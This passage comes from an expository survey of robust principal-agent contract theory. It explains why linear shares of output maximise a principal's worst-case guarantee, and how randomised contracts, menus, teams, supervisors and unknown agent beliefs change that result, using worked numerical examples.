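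y − w(y) ≥ κ + λ·w(y), with λ > 0.

The principal's guarantee comes from an inequality under which her profit is at least a constant plus a multiple of what she pays. She knows very little about what the agent will do, but she knows that he will earn at least U₀, so the inequality gives a lower bound on her own payoff. Carroll shows that every contract with a positive guarantee gets it from such an inequality, except the contract that pays nothing. For a linear contract the two sides are equal at every output, so none of the guarantee is lost.

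*Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter proof that uses linear programming. Only the action the agent ends up choosing affects the principal, so it is enough to consider one unknown action at a time. The linear program finds the outcome probabilities and cost of that action that minimise her profit, subject to the agent earning at least U₀. Its dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value, maximises λ·U₀ + κ over the numbers λ and κ, subject to the inequality above holding at every output. The principal can then raise each payment until the inequality holds with equality, which gives the contract (y − κ)/(1 + λ). This is the support line again, and the paper notes that the two proofs are essentially the same.

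Carroll also includes a third argument, suggested by Lucas Maestri, which replaces a contract with a fixed share of output. The share equals the contract's average pay for the best known action divided by that action's average output. The bonus of 141 pays 35.4 on average for careful work that yields 100, so the matching share is 35.4 per cent, which also happens to guarantee 18.9. Maestri's argument is quicker, but Carroll does not see how to extend it to contracts that depend on several measurements, whereas the support-line argument extends to them easily.

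Some non-linear contracts guarantee as much as the best linear one. Suppose the possible outputs are still 0, 100 and 200, but the only known way of working yields 0 or 200 with equal chances and costs 25. A contract that pays 100 for the top output and nothing for the middle one then guarantees 25, as much as the half share. Carroll shows that if every known action, apart from doing nothing, can lead to every possible output, then every contract with the highest guarantee is linear.

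### The best share

If the known action that matters most to the agent has expected output E[y] and cost c, the guarantee of a share α is

(1 − α)·E[y] − (1 − α)/α · c = E[y] + c − (α·E[y] + c/α).

The principal wants the last bracket to be as small as possible. Raising α increases its first term and reduces its second, and the sum is smallest when the two are equal, at

α = √(c/E[y]).

The guarantee is then

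(√E[y] − √c)².

The principal calculates this guarantee for each known action and picks the action with the highest one. In the running example, high effort guarantees her (10 − 5)² = 25 when the agent's share is √(25/100) = 0.5. Low effort costs the agent nothing, so the best share is zero and the guarantee is 20.

The best share to pay the agent depends only on the ratio of the action's cost to its expected output. If the cost is 1 per cent of expected output, the principal should pay a 10 per cent share and can guarantee herself 81 per cent of that expected output. If the cost is 64 per cent, she should pay an 80 per cent share and can guarantee herself only 4 per cent, although the action creates a surplus of 36 per cent.

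The action with the highest guarantee may not create the most value, because the formula uses square roots. If high effort cost 30, the principal would offer a share of 54.8 per cent and guarantee herself 20.5. If it cost more than about 30.6, her guarantee would be higher if she paid nothing and settled for low effort. Just above that cost, high effort would still create a surplus of about 69, compared with 20 from low effort.

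This share also differs from the one she would choose if she were sure her list was complete. In the running example, the best linear contract for a complete list pays 31.25 per cent, which is the bonus of 62.5. Many economic models assume that the principal knows everything about the agent's options and require the contract to be linear to keep the mathematics manageable. Carroll warns that the theorem does not justify this practice.

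### Can output really be free?

The worst unknown action for the principal is always one that costs the agent nothing. Carroll says an immediate criticism of the model is that it lets the agent produce large amounts of output at no cost. For example, a principal who has hired many builders may not know every way to build a wall, but she knows that building one takes effort.

Carroll responds by adding this knowledge to the model. Suppose the principal knows that any action with expected output m costs at least b(m), where b is convex, meaning that the minimum cost rises at a constant or increasing rate. The unknown actions can be any that cost at least this much, and Carroll proves that a linear contract is still best.

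Knowing a minimum cost can improve the principal's guarantee considerably. In the running example, low effort yields 20 for free. Suppose the principal also knows that each unit of expected output beyond 20 costs the agent at least 0.25. Under a half share, high effort still earns him 25 net of cost. An unknown action must now have an expected output of at least 80 to match that, because producing 80 costs him at least 15. She then keeps at least 40, instead of 25. The best share falls slightly, to about 44 per cent, and guarantees her 41.3.

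The principal has to be sure that the minimum also holds for methods she has never thought of, which is a demanding requirement. In this example, though, if she were wrong and free output were possible, the 44 per cent share would still guarantee her 24.3, only slightly less than the 25 guaranteed by the half share.

Carroll also lets the minimum cost depend on the averages of any variables that both parties can observe, not just on average output. The best contract is then provably affine in those variables, meaning that it pays a fixed amount per unit of each, plus a constant. A shop owner who knows that serving more customers takes more work, however much they spend, would have a reason to base the manager's pay on the number of customers as well as on sales.

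In this version of the model, the best contract may not be linear in output. Suppose the principal knows that reliable output costs more to produce than erratic output with the same average, and that the minimum cost falls in proportion to the variance. Variance depends on the average of y², where y is output, so y² becomes one of the variables and the best contract is a quadratic function of output.

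### Which assumptions the result needs

The range of possible unknown actions has to be wide enough, but the agent need not have many of them. Carroll shows that the guarantees stay the same if the principal thinks the agent has at most one action she does not know about, as long as it could be any action. If she believed that unknown actions could only be slight variations on known ones, Q might lie inside the region instead of on its edge, in which case there would be no support line. The principal also does not need to be sure of A₀. She can consider several possible lists, and U₀ is then what the agent is certain to earn whichever list is right.

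If the principal knows the agent's options exactly, a linear contract is in general no longer the best. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, if the agent's cost is proportional to his output raised to a power k, paying him a single rate per unit costs the principal k times as much as reimbursing him. With quadratic costs, she pays twice as much.

Limited liability is essential, because without it the principal could sell the running example's project to the agent for 75 and get that sum whatever else he could do. No contract could guarantee more, because the known actions may be all he has, and they create a surplus of at most 75. Limited liability therefore reduces her best guarantee from 75 to 25. If the law sets a minimum payment other than zero, the best contract pays that minimum plus a share of output.

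The agent may also have a better offer elsewhere, so that he accepts the contract only if a known action earns him at least some amount, say 40. A half share earns him 25. The principal could add a fixed payment of 15, but this would reduce her guarantee to 10. She does better by raising the share to 65 per cent, because high effort then earns him exactly 40 and her guarantee is 21.5. Carroll proves that, in general, the best contract is still linear. Each unit of fixed pay costs the principal a full unit, while a larger share also gives the agent less reason to choose an action that produces little.

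Private benefits are a more serious problem. So far, every action's cost to the agent has been zero or more, but he might enjoy some actions or profit from them on the side, for instance by taking materials home. If such a benefit could be worth at most d, the principal can add d to the cost of every action, which leaves the agent's choices unchanged, and apply the formula to the new costs. In the running example, d = 11 raises the best share to 60 per cent and lowers the guarantee to 16. With d = 39, she pays 80 per cent and is guaranteed 4. Once d reaches 75, the whole surplus from high effort, no contract guarantees her anything. Carroll therefore considers the model unsuitable where the agent might be able to steal all the output.

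Carroll notes that nearly the same proof works if the two parties are risk-averse and their utility functions are known, but the straight line then relates their utilities instead of their money. A risk-averse agent would therefore not generally receive a fixed share of output.

The usual assumption is that an agent who is indifferent between actions chooses the one the principal prefers. Kambhampati and colleagues assume the opposite, which may seem better suited to a worst-case analysis, and find the same highest guarantee. The assumption matters in a corner case, such as paying nothing in the running example. There the principal gets 20 only because the agent chooses low effort over idleness when neither earns him anything. If she doubted that he would, she could offer him a tiny share of output and guarantee herself almost as much.

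### Should she judge a contract by its worst case?

Few people plan only for the worst case, but Carroll (2018) points out in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* that few people assign a probability to every possibility and maximise their average payoff either. Real decisions fall somewhere between these two extremes, where they are hard to model, and studying either extreme can be informative. On this view, the guarantee is also a useful measure of how much a contract secures for the principal when she knows very little, whether or not anyone chose the contract for that reason.

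This is a good defence of the model as a way of studying contracts, but a principal still has to decide whether to use the half share. If her list is complete, the half share earns her 18.75 less than the bonus of 62.5. But the agent may also have a free action that succeeds with probability p. If p is between 0.1 and 0.25, he takes it under the bonus of 62.5 and ignores it under the half share, so she earns 50 with the half share and between 13.75 and 34.4 with the bonus. If p is above 0.25, he takes it under both contracts, and she earns more with the smaller bonus. The half share is therefore better for her only when p is between 0.1 and 0.25.

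Suppose she thinks that, if such an action exists, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.25. Of these two contracts, she should then prefer the half share only if she thinks the probability that the action exists is above about 42 per cent. A principal who can make such estimates has little reason to look only at the worst case. The guarantee is more useful to a principal who has no idea what other actions the agent might have.

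Carroll also has to explain why the principal can assign probabilities to the outcomes of each action but not to the actions themselves. One justification is that an action's risks come from familiar physical events, such as weather or equipment failures, while the set of everything an agent might do is too abstract to assign probabilities to. This justification is plausible for known actions and matters less for unknown ones, because the principal considers every possible outcome distribution for those.

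A principal who thinks her list is nearly right may not need to allow for every possible action. Carroll's survey describes a milder approach in which she starts with the contract she would otherwise use and protects it against small errors. Carroll and Meng applied this approach to hidden effort. If her model is wrong by a small amount ε, she can limit her loss to the order of √ε by giving the agent a small extra fraction of her profit, and no contract can reduce the loss to a smaller order. When the errors are small, she gives up much less than with the half share, but she has no protection against a method she has never heard of.

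Another objection is that the worst-case criterion may not settle which contract to use. Tilman Börgers pointed out in 2017 that a mechanism can have the best worst case and still be weakly dominated, meaning that some other mechanism is never worse and sometimes better. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026) shows that the problem is common in models of pricing, auctions and public goods, where the criterion can leave many mechanisms tied. Kambhampati breaks the ties by comparing mechanisms in the worst case first, then in the next-worst case, and so on. This selects efficient mechanisms in the pricing and auction models, but in the public goods model it selects one that becomes severely inefficient as the number of people grows.

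The objection is weaker against Carroll's linear contract. If every known action apart from doing nothing can lead to every output, only linear contracts achieve the highest guarantee among contracts that the principal fixes in advance. Any such contract that dominated the best share would guarantee at least as much, so it would also be linear, and it would be the same contract unless two shares tie. Kambhampati and colleagues show that the principal can raise her guarantee by choosing the share at random. When no known action can lead to a particular output, the criterion does little to determine the payment for it. In the example where the known way of working yields only 0 or 200, the principal could pay anything from 0 to 50 for an output of 100 and still guarantee herself 25.

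## Can the principal do better by randomising or by offering a menu?

In the running example, offering the agent a 50 per cent share of output guarantees the principal 25, and no other single contract guarantees more. Suppose instead that she tosses a coin, offers him 30 per cent on heads and 50 per cent on tails, and shows him the result before he starts work. Her guarantee rises to 30, although a 30 per cent share on its own guarantees only 14.

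The reason is clearer if we treat the worst case as the choice of an imaginary adversary, whom economists call Nature, who decides which unknown actions the agent has. If the principal offers only the half share, Nature adds the familiar free action with an expected output just above 50, and the principal earns 25. If she offers only the 30 per cent share, Nature adds nothing, because the agent already prefers low effort, which leaves her 14.

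When the principal tosses a coin to choose the contract, Nature has to fix which actions are available to the agent before the toss. If Nature adds the free action that yields 50, the agent takes it after either result, and the principal earns 35 after heads and 25 after tails, an average of 30. If Nature adds nothing, the agent works hard only after tails, and the principal earns 14 after heads and 50 after tails, an average of 32. No other addition brings her average below 30.

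Carroll had already seen that Nature's advantage comes from choosing the agent's actions after seeing the contract. If the principal knew about the free action that yields 50, she would pay nothing and keep all 50. He proved that, whenever the best single contract pays the agent a positive share, for every possible set of actions some contract would earn her more than the guarantee, by at least a fixed margin. He therefore suspected that a lottery over contracts would help, and left finding the best one as an open question.

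Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proved him right. Under the same condition, the principal can raise her guarantee by choosing with equal probability between the best share and a slightly smaller one. The agent's worst-case output stays the same, and the principal pays less for it half the time.

### When does Nature move?

The gain from randomising depends on whether the adversary chooses the agent's actions before or after the draw, a distinction Peng and Tang (2024) make in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*. An adversary who chooses afterwards holds the principal to 14 after heads and 25 after tails, so the coin guarantees only 19.5. Against such an adversary, a lottery is worth the average of its contracts' separate guarantees, which never exceeds the best of them.

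Kambhampati and colleagues argue that Nature should move first if the uncertainty concerns something physical, such as which agent the principal has hired or which production methods exist, because a coin toss just before she presents the contract cannot change either. Howard Raiffa suggested in 1961 that people could hedge against unknown odds by tossing a coin. Later theorists, including Kota Saito, replied that a person may reasonably believe the toss leaves her as exposed as before. Decision theory has axioms for both attitudes, so it does not settle which the principal should have.

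In practice, the principal has to draw the share after choosing the agent. If she announces a share and then invites applications, the share influences who applies, and so which actions the agent has. The agent can search for new methods after seeing his share without causing a problem, as long as what he could find does not depend on the draw, because searching is then one of his actions.

Randomising also helps only if the agent sees which contract was drawn before he acts. If he doesn't, he responds to the average contract, which in the coin example is a 40 per cent share that guarantees the principal 22.5.

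### The best lottery

Kambhampati and colleagues prove that the principal can take any lottery over finitely many contracts, including ones with bonuses or thresholds, replace each contract with a linear one, keep the probabilities, and guarantee herself at least as much.

In the proof, Nature chooses one action for each contract in the lottery. Under each contract, the agent must prefer that contract's action to the known actions and to the actions chosen for the other contracts. The second condition makes the problem harder than with a single contract, because changing one contract can affect what the agent does under another.

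The proof gets around this by showing that these temptations need not form a cycle. Suppose two contracts are equally likely, and the agent holding either one would prefer the action meant for the other. If nature swapped the two actions, total output and total cost would stay the same and the agent would earn more, so the principal would earn less. The original actions therefore could not have been the worst case. Without cycles, any lottery that includes non-linear contracts has a non-linear contract whose action tempts only agents with linear contracts, if anyone. The principal replaces that contract with its support line, as in the proof for a single contract, and repeats the step until all her contracts are linear.

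That leaves the choice of shares and their probabilities. Let e(α) be the expected output the agent chooses to produce when his share is α. If his share rises slightly, his payoff rises by e(α) times the increase. His payoff at share α is therefore at most the integral of e from 0 to α, and it is at least U₀(α), his best payoff from the known actions. So whatever Nature does,

∫₀^α e(t) dt ≥ U₀(α).

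The principal keeps (1 − α)·e(α) when she draws α. If she makes the probability density of each share proportional to 1/(1 − α), up to some highest share a, the factor 1 − α cancels. Her expected payoff is then the integral of e from 0 to a, divided by −ln(1 − a), and this is at least U₀(a)/(−ln(1 − a)). She picks the highest share α* that makes this bound as large as possible, so her guarantee is

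max over α of U₀(α)/(−ln(1 − α)),

and the probability that she draws a share of α or less is ln(1 − α)/ln(1 − α*).

In the running example, the highest share is about 0.62, which gives the agent 36.8 from high effort. Dividing this by −ln(1 − 0.62), which is about 0.96, gives a guarantee of 38.2. The average share is about 36 per cent, well below the half share, but the share exceeds half in about 28 per cent of draws.

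The principal can get most of this without a continuous lottery. If she draws from shares of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 per cent, with probabilities of 11, 13, 14, 17, 20 and 25 per cent, the same reasoning gives a guarantee of 35.2. Peng and Tang, who found the best lottery independently, also extend it to teams, where one draw scales every member's share in proportion.

### Why no other lottery guarantees more

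To show that 38.2 is the limit, it is enough to find one set of actions against which no contract earns more. Call the guarantee v. Suppose the agent can produce any expected output up to v for free, and any higher expected output m, up to 100, at a cost of

m − v − v·ln(m/v).

This set includes both known actions. Low effort yields 20 at zero cost, and the formula gives a cost of exactly 25 for an output of 100.

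At output m, an extra unit of output costs the agent 1 − v/m. With a share α, he keeps producing until this cost equals α, at an output of v/(1 − α). The principal keeps the fraction 1 − α of that output, so every share in her lottery earns her exactly v = 38.2.

Other contracts cannot beat this. If the agent's expected output m is v or less, the principal cannot earn more than v. If m is greater than v, the agent could mix in a small chance δ of zero output. This would save him about δ·(m − v) in costs and lose him at most δ times his expected pay. Since he chooses not to, his expected pay must be at least m − v, which leaves the principal no more than v.

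Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that the principal doesn't have to commit to the lottery. Every share she might draw earns her the same against these actions, so she has no reason to discard the one she draws. But this works only if she continues to treat Nature's choice as already made. If she drew a 5 per cent share and then recalculated the worst case, she would find that this share guarantees her only 19 and would want to switch to the half share.

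### What the lottery gains and costs

Kambhampati and colleagues give an example in which the best single contract pays the agent nothing. One known action yields 4 and costs the agent 1, and another yields 1.25 for free. The best single share for the costly action guarantees the principal only 1, while paying nothing guarantees 1.25. A lottery over shares up to about 0.62 guarantees 1.53. The agent also gains, because he now gets a positive share.

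The costly action here has the same ratio of cost to output as high effort in the running example, so the lottery is the same. The lottery stops helping only when the free action is productive enough, which in the running example would mean low effort yielding 38.2 or more.

When the principal knows only one action, both guarantees depend on that action's cost relative to its expected output. The table gives the guarantees as percentages of that output.

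| Cost | Best single share | Its guarantee | Highest share in the lottery | Lottery's guarantee | Ratio of guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 81% | 14% | 86% | 1.06 |
| 25% | 50% | 25% | 62% | 38% | 1.53 |
| 64% | 80% | 4% | 89% | 11% | 2.8 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.3% | 98% | 2% | 7.8 |

Both papers prove that the ratio grows without limit as the cost approaches the output, but the amounts involved become tiny. When the cost is 90 per cent of output, the lottery secures 2 per cent of output for the principal, out of a surplus of 10 per cent. Her absolute gain is larger when the cost is moderate.

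If the principal's list turns out to be complete, she earns less from the lottery than from a half share. In the running example, her expected payoff from the lottery depends only on how much the agent could earn at the highest share, 62 per cent. She gets exactly 38.2 if the list is complete, or if the unknown action is no better for the agent than high effort at that share. A half share would earn her 50 with a complete list, so she gives up 11.8 in that case to gain 13.2 in the half share's worst case.

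With a complete list, the agent is also worse off, earning 15.3 on average compared with 25 under the half share. In about 39 per cent of draws his share is below 31.25 per cent, and he chooses low effort.

### Why a menu adds nothing

Carroll proved that no menu of contracts gives the principal a higher guarantee than the best single contract, even though the agent knows what he can do and his choice from a menu might reveal some of this to her.

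Take any menu, and let w be the contract the agent would pick if he had only the known actions. Suppose w on its own guaranteed less than the menu does. Then there is some unknown action that he would choose under w and that would leave the principal with less than the menu's guarantee. Now suppose he has that action and can choose from the whole menu. The action earns him more under w than any known action earns him under any contract on the menu, so he takes it. He may pick a different contract, but only one that pays him at least as much for that action as w does. The principal therefore earns no more than she would under w, which contradicts the menu's guarantee.

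A menu can also lower the principal's guarantee. Suppose the principal offers the half share alongside a contract that pays 80 for success and 10 for failure. With only the known actions, the agent takes the half share and works hard, which earns him 25. But if he also has a free action that succeeds slightly more than 21 per cent of the time, he can earn just over 25 under the new contract, so he switches. The principal's guarantee falls from 25 to about 17.9.

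Carroll left open whether a lottery over menus could do better. Kambhampati and colleagues show that it cannot, because the set of actions that limits the principal's payoff to 38.2 under every contract does so whichever contract the agent picks from a menu.

In some robust models, lotteries do not help. Rosenthal (2025), in *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs*, studies a principal who knows the agent's possible efforts and their costs but not what he believes about how effort affects output. In one example, three levels of effort cost 0, 5 and 20, and both parties know that they yield 40, 80 and 120 on average. A share of 3/8 guarantees the principal 75. Rosenthal finds a single belief the agent might hold under which no contract could earn her more than 75, so neither a lottery nor a menu can raise her guarantee. In Carroll's model, no single set of actions limits the principal to 25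 under every contract, which is why a lottery can raise her guarantee.

### Menus when the principal has a prior

A menu does not always help a Bayesian principal either. *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard* (Gottlieb and Moreira, 2022) studies a principal who has a prior over agents who differ in their costs, in how their effort affects outcomes, or in both. The agents are risk-neutral and have limited liability. If a project can only succeed or fail, a single contract is optimal whatever the prior.

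A bonus of 112.5 induces high effort whether it costs the agent 25 or 45, but it overpays the agent whose cost is 25. Suppose the principal adds a contract with a bonus of 62.5 for this agent. After the cost of effort, he earns 31.25 from the large bonus and only 6.25 from the small one, so he would need a fixed payment of 25 to switch. His expected pay would then be 56.25, the same as before. Worse, the agent whose cost is 45 would also take the new contract and choose low effort, because that would earn him 31.25 instead of 11.25.

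Gottlieb and Moreira show that the principal can improve any such menu by keeping only the contract with the largest bonus. Each agent had chosen the contract that paid him most for his intended effort, so the same effort now costs her no more than before. The larger bonus also leads him to succeed at least as often, and each extra success is worth more to her than the bonus. The argument relies on limited liability, which ensures that no agent leaves when his contract is removed, and on risk neutrality, because a risk-averse agent might value a smaller bonus as insurance.

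With more than two outcomes, the result needs multiplicative separability, which means that every change of effort by any agent shifts the outcome probabilities in the same pattern, and only the size of the shift may differ. The change in the probability of outcome x is then k·h(x), where h is the same for all agents and pairs of efforts and k can vary.

One of their examples shows what happens when the condition fails. There are three outcomes, with probabilities (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) from lowest to highest if the agent doesn't work. Effort costs the agent 0.5 and moves 0.25 of probability from the lowest outcome to the middle one for one kind of agent, or to the top one for the other kind. If the agent can choose between a contract that pays 2 for the middle outcome and one that pays 2 for the top outcome, both kinds work, at an expected cost of 1 to the principal. A single contract that induces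 effort from both kinds has to pay 2 for each of these outcomes, which raises the expected cost to 1.5.

The condition also fails in Alon and colleagues' example with a low-cost and a high-cost agent. There, moving from no work to light work shifts probability between different outcomes than moving from light to heavy work does. Their menu earns the principal 11 on average, compared with 10 from the best single contract. Carroll's theorem needs no such condition, because his principal counts only what she earns in the worst case, and gains from sorting agents in other cases do not raise that amount.

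## When does robustness lead to a share of output, and when to another contract?

In Carroll's model, the principal knows some of the agent's actions exactly and nothing about the rest. A principal may instead know every action but not how risky each one is, what the agent believes about it, or what the agent's supervisor knows. A linear contract gives the principal the highest worst-case payoff under a broad range of assumptions, according to Dütting and colleagues, and the exceptions help to explain why.

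### When the principal knows only averages

Suppose the principal in the running example knows all the agent's actions and their costs. She also knows that high effort yields 100 on average and low effort 20, and that output lies between 0 and 200, but she does not know how output is spread around these averages. High effort might yield exactly 100 every time, or 200 half the time and 0 otherwise.

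*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* proves that a linear contract has the best worst case here, and Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, gives a shorter argument. Take any contract w, and let Nature make every action all-or-nothing, so that an action with average output m yields 200 with probability m/200 and nothing otherwise. The agent's expected pay for that action is

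w(0) + (w(200) − w(0))·m/200.

The agent would expect the same payment from a contract whose payments lie on the straight line joining w(0) and w(200), so the two contracts have the same effect here. The straight-line contract has that effect in every other situation too, because its expected payment depends only on average output. The principal's worst case under it is therefore at least as good as under w. Dropping the fixed payment w(0) saves the principal money without changing what the agent prefers, and leaves a share of output.

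In the example, the earlier share of 31.25 per cent still works and leaves the principal 68.75 on average, whatever the spread of output around its mean. A flat payment of 31.25 for any output of at least 100 would also work if high effort always yielded exactly 100. But if output is all-or-nothing under both actions, this payment gives the agent 15.6 on average if he works hard and 3.1 if he doesn't. The difference is less than the 25 that high effort costs him, so he shirks and the principal gets 16.9.

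The guarantee of 68.75 is much higher than Carroll's 25 because this principal faces no unknown actions. The 37.5 per cent share that covers any cost up to 30 gives the same guarantee.

The principal has to pay the share only on output above the lowest possible level. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* gives an example where a free action always yields 1 and another, which costs the agent 4/3, always yields 3. The principal keeps 5/3 if she pays the agent two thirds of output above 1, but at most 1 if she pays a share of the whole output.

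With several tasks, there is no single best and worst outcome to join with a line. For example, a shop owner might pay a manager for both sales and repeat customers, knowing only how effort affects the average of each. For each choice of effort, Zuo finds the most the agent could expect to earn under any distribution of results with the averages that effort produces. These maximum values form the contract's concave envelope. Zuo then picks the effort at which the envelope exceeds the agent's cost by the most, and draws a plane that touches the envelope there from above.

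The plane is a contract that pays a fixed rate for each task plus a constant, and it makes that effort the agent's best choice. Nature can make that effort produce only outcomes for which the plane and the original contract pay the same. The original contract then induces the same effort for the same pay, so its worst case is no better than the plane's. Unlike the argument for one task, this one requires the agent's cost to rise at an increasing rate. Zuo extends the result to an agent who works for several principals, each with her own contract. Whatever contracts they use, some set of affine contracts gives every principal at least as good a worst case.

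The agent may be as unsure about probabilities as the principal. In *Moral Hazard, Uncertain Technologies, and Linear Contracts*, Dumav and Khan (2019) assume that both parties know the possible actions, but that each action could lead to any of a set of distributions. Both judge by the worst distribution in the set, and the agent's sets may be narrower than the principal's. Linear contracts are optimal because they make the two parties fear the same thing. Suppose both know that high effort yields 100 on average, and the contract pays 100 for an output of 200 and nothing otherwise. The agent fears that high effort always yields exactly 100, which would earn him nothing. The principal fears that it yields 200 half the time and nothing otherwise, which would cost her 50 on average. A half share pays 50 on average in both cases.

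### Teams

Dai and Toikka (2022), in *Robust Incentives for Teams*, study a principal who pays several agents but may not know every action available to them. Their 2017 draft illustrates the danger with a tournament in which two salespeople compete for a bonus. Whoever sells more gets it, and they split it if they tie. If each can also sabotage the other at no cost, a saboteur wins when the other works as usual and ties when the other sabotages too. Each does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. Both therefore sabotage, and the principal pays the bonus even though nobody sells anything.

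Paying each salesperson a commission on his own sales carries the same risk, because one might still gain by taking the other's customers. The draft proves that only a contract that aligns the agents' interests can guarantee the principal more than paying nothing would. Interests are aligned when no two agents ever disagree about which of two outcome distributions is better. When interests conflict, Nature can add free actions that each agent prefers in turn, until the team produces nothing.

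A contract that aligns the agents' interests pays them all according to a single measure of the team's performance, even if the principal can measure each person's work separately. Once each agent's share of total pay is fixed, Carroll's argument implies that the total should be linear in output. If the team has no outside owner and divides everything it earns among its members, the only aligned contracts give each member a fixed share. Dai and Toikka see this as a reason for profit-sharing in partnerships.

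The result depends on the principal being unable to rule out sabotage. If she knew that two salespeople worked in separate towns and could not affect each other's sales, she could treat them separately and pay each a share of his own sales.

Aligned interests do not prevent free-riding. If each partner can also idle at no cost, the formulas in the draft imply that the best shares guarantee the team a surplus of

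E[y] − (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²,

as long as this is positive, where c₁, c₂ and so on are the partners' costs. Take a project that yields 100 and costs 25 in total. One person working alone and keeping all the output is sure of 75. If two partners split the cost equally, the guarantee is 50, with three it is 25, and with four it is zero, although the project still creates a surplus of 75.

Suppose two partners each bear a cost of 12.5 and receive half the output. If one discovers a free way of working that reduces output by slightly less than 25, he saves 12.5 and loses slightly less than that in pay, so he switches. The other partner then does the same, and output falls to about 50.

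Zuo considers teams whose members know only average results and are averse to this uncertainty. If even one member's contract is not affine, nobody works in the only equilibrium that is robust to the uncertainty. This conclusion is much harsher than Dai and Toikka's, and it relies on a demanding definition of equilibrium.

In Carroll and Bolte (2023), *Robust contracting under double moral hazard*, the principal and the agent both exert hidden effort, and there is no limited liability. Selling the project to the agent would leave the principal with no reason to work. The best contract instead gives the agent a constant share of output in return for a fixed fee.

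### When a supervisor stands between principal and agent

Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, ask what these linear results have in common. They replace the agent with a counterparty that may have any internal structure, and describe it only by the output distributions that might follow each contract. A linear contract has the best worst case if these sets have two properties:

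- **Richness.** If the counterparty might respond to a contract with some distribution, it might also respond with any other that has the same expected output and at least as much expected pay.
- **Responsiveness.** Suppose a new contract pays at least as much as the old one for everything the counterparty might have done, and no more for something it would not have done. Then it still does not do that thing.

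Because of Richness, the principal must assume that the counterparty will extract the highest possible pay for any expected output. In her worst case, the counterparty therefore takes the largest fraction of output. Suppose she switches to a linear contract that pays this fraction. The new contract pays at least as much as the old one for higher expected outputs and no more for lower ones, so by Responsiveness the counterparty has no new reason to produce less.

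Walton and Carroll use a model with a supervisor to show that Responsiveness matters. The principal pays the supervisor, who writes a separate contract with the agent and keeps the difference. The principal knows only some of the agent's actions. Walton and Carroll compare three assumptions about what the supervisor knows, all of which satisfy Richness.

If the supervisor knows everything the agent can do, a linear contract is best. The same is true if the supervisor may know more than the principal but also worries about unknown actions, and so also maximises a worst-case payoff. Of the situations the principal has to consider, only those in which the supervisor can get some result without paying the agent turn out to matter. In these, the supervisor picks whatever brings in the most pay, as a single agent would.

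The principal still cannot treat the supervisor and the agent as one person. Suppose the agent can produce 100 at a cost of 20, or idle, and the principal pays out half of output. The agent also has a free action, unknown to her, that yields 100 with probability 0.4. A single agent would earn 30 from the costly action and 20 from the free one, so he would work. A supervisor can earn the same 20 by paying the agent nothing and letting him take the free action. To get the agent to work, the supervisor would have to pay him 33.3 for producing 100, because the agent would get 40% of any such payment in expectation from the free action. That would leave the supervisor only 16.7, so he pays nothing and the agent does not work.

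The supervisor therefore reduces what the principal can guarantee. If the only known actions are idling and high effort from the running example, the half share guarantees 25 to a principal who deals directly with the agent. With a fully informed supervisor, Walton and Carroll's formulas give a best share of about 57 per cent and a guarantee of 9.7. If the supervisor may know more than the principal but is also cautious, the share is 63 per cent and the guarantee 5.1.

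A linear contract is not optimal when the supervisor knows exactly what the principal knows. In Walton and Carroll's example, the agent can produce 75 at a cost of 32, produce 105 at a cost of 50, or do nothing. The best linear contract pays the supervisor two thirds of output, which is 50 if output is 75 and 70 if it is 105. The supervisor can guarantee itself (√50 − √32)² = 2 by aiming for 75, but only 1.7 by aiming for 105. It therefore chooses 75 and passes 80 per cent of its pay on to the agent, which guarantees the principal 5.

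The principal would prefer the supervisor to aim for 105, but with a linear contract she would have to pay more than 79 per cent of output for that. She can do it more cheaply by still paying 70 for an output of 105 but nothing for 75. The supervisor then aims for 105 and gives the agent about 85 per cent, which makes the agent harder to tempt away, and the principal's guarantee rises to 5.42.

The principal gains this 0.42 only if she knows exactly what the supervisor knows. If the supervisor might know one more action, then in the worst case that action yields 105 with some probability and nothing otherwise, and the supervisor chooses it instead. Paying nothing for 75 then does not help the principal.

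Walton and Carroll also prove a partial converse. Suppose a slightly stronger version of Richness holds but Responsiveness fails between two contracts, neither of them trivially bad. Then, for some way of valuing the outcomes, a non-linear contract guarantees the principal more than any linear one.

### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

In Rosenthal's model, the parties agree on the average output of each effort, but the principal does not know how the agent thinks output is spread around it. Unlike a principal who knows only averages, she has her own estimate of the spread, which she uses to calculate what she expects to pay. The agent's beliefs affect only what he does.

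Rosenthal shows that the best contract then has the form

w(y) = max(αy + β, 0),

which can mean no pay up to a threshold and a fixed share of everything above it. Take the example from the previous section, in which low, medium and high effort cost 0, 5 and 20 and yield 40, 80 and 120 on average, and suppose that output cannot exceed 160. The principal believes that each effort yields its average for certain. The 3/8 share, the cheapest linear contract that is sure to induce high effort, leaves her 75.

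Paying the agent all output above 80 guarantees the principal 80. If he believes output is certain, high effort earns him 40 − 20 = 20. The belief most favorable to low effort is that it yields 160 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, and even then he expects only 20 from it. So he never strictly prefers low effort, but he may choose either medium or high effort. By her estimate, medium effort produces 80 and she pays him nothing, while high effort produces 120 and she pays him 40, so she keeps 80 either way.

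If she had no estimate of her own, this contract would be a poor choice. Medium effort might really yield 160 half the time, in which case she would pay 40 on average and keep only 40.

The threshold also stops working if output can be much higher. If it can reach 250, an agent might believe that low effort yields 250 with probability 0.16 and nothing otherwise. He would then expect 27.2 from low effort, more than the 20 that high effort guarantees him, and the principal might end up with 40. The 3/8 share is then the best contract. Rosenthal proves that a linear contract is always best if the range of possible outputs is wide enough. Roughly four times the gap between the highest and lowest average is sufficient, provided the range extends far enough on both sides.

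Whether the threshold is worth using also depends on the costs. If medium effort costs 8 instead of 5, a 30 per cent share is enough to induce high effort whatever the agent believes. That share leaves the principal 84, and no other contract does better.

### When the agent searches

Carroll's agent chooses one action. In Durandard, Vaidya and Xu (2025), *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search*, the agent explores projects one after another, as an inventor might try out designs. He pays a cost each time and finally hands over one of the results. The principal knows one of his projects and sees only the result he hands over. The best contracts in this model resemble debt.

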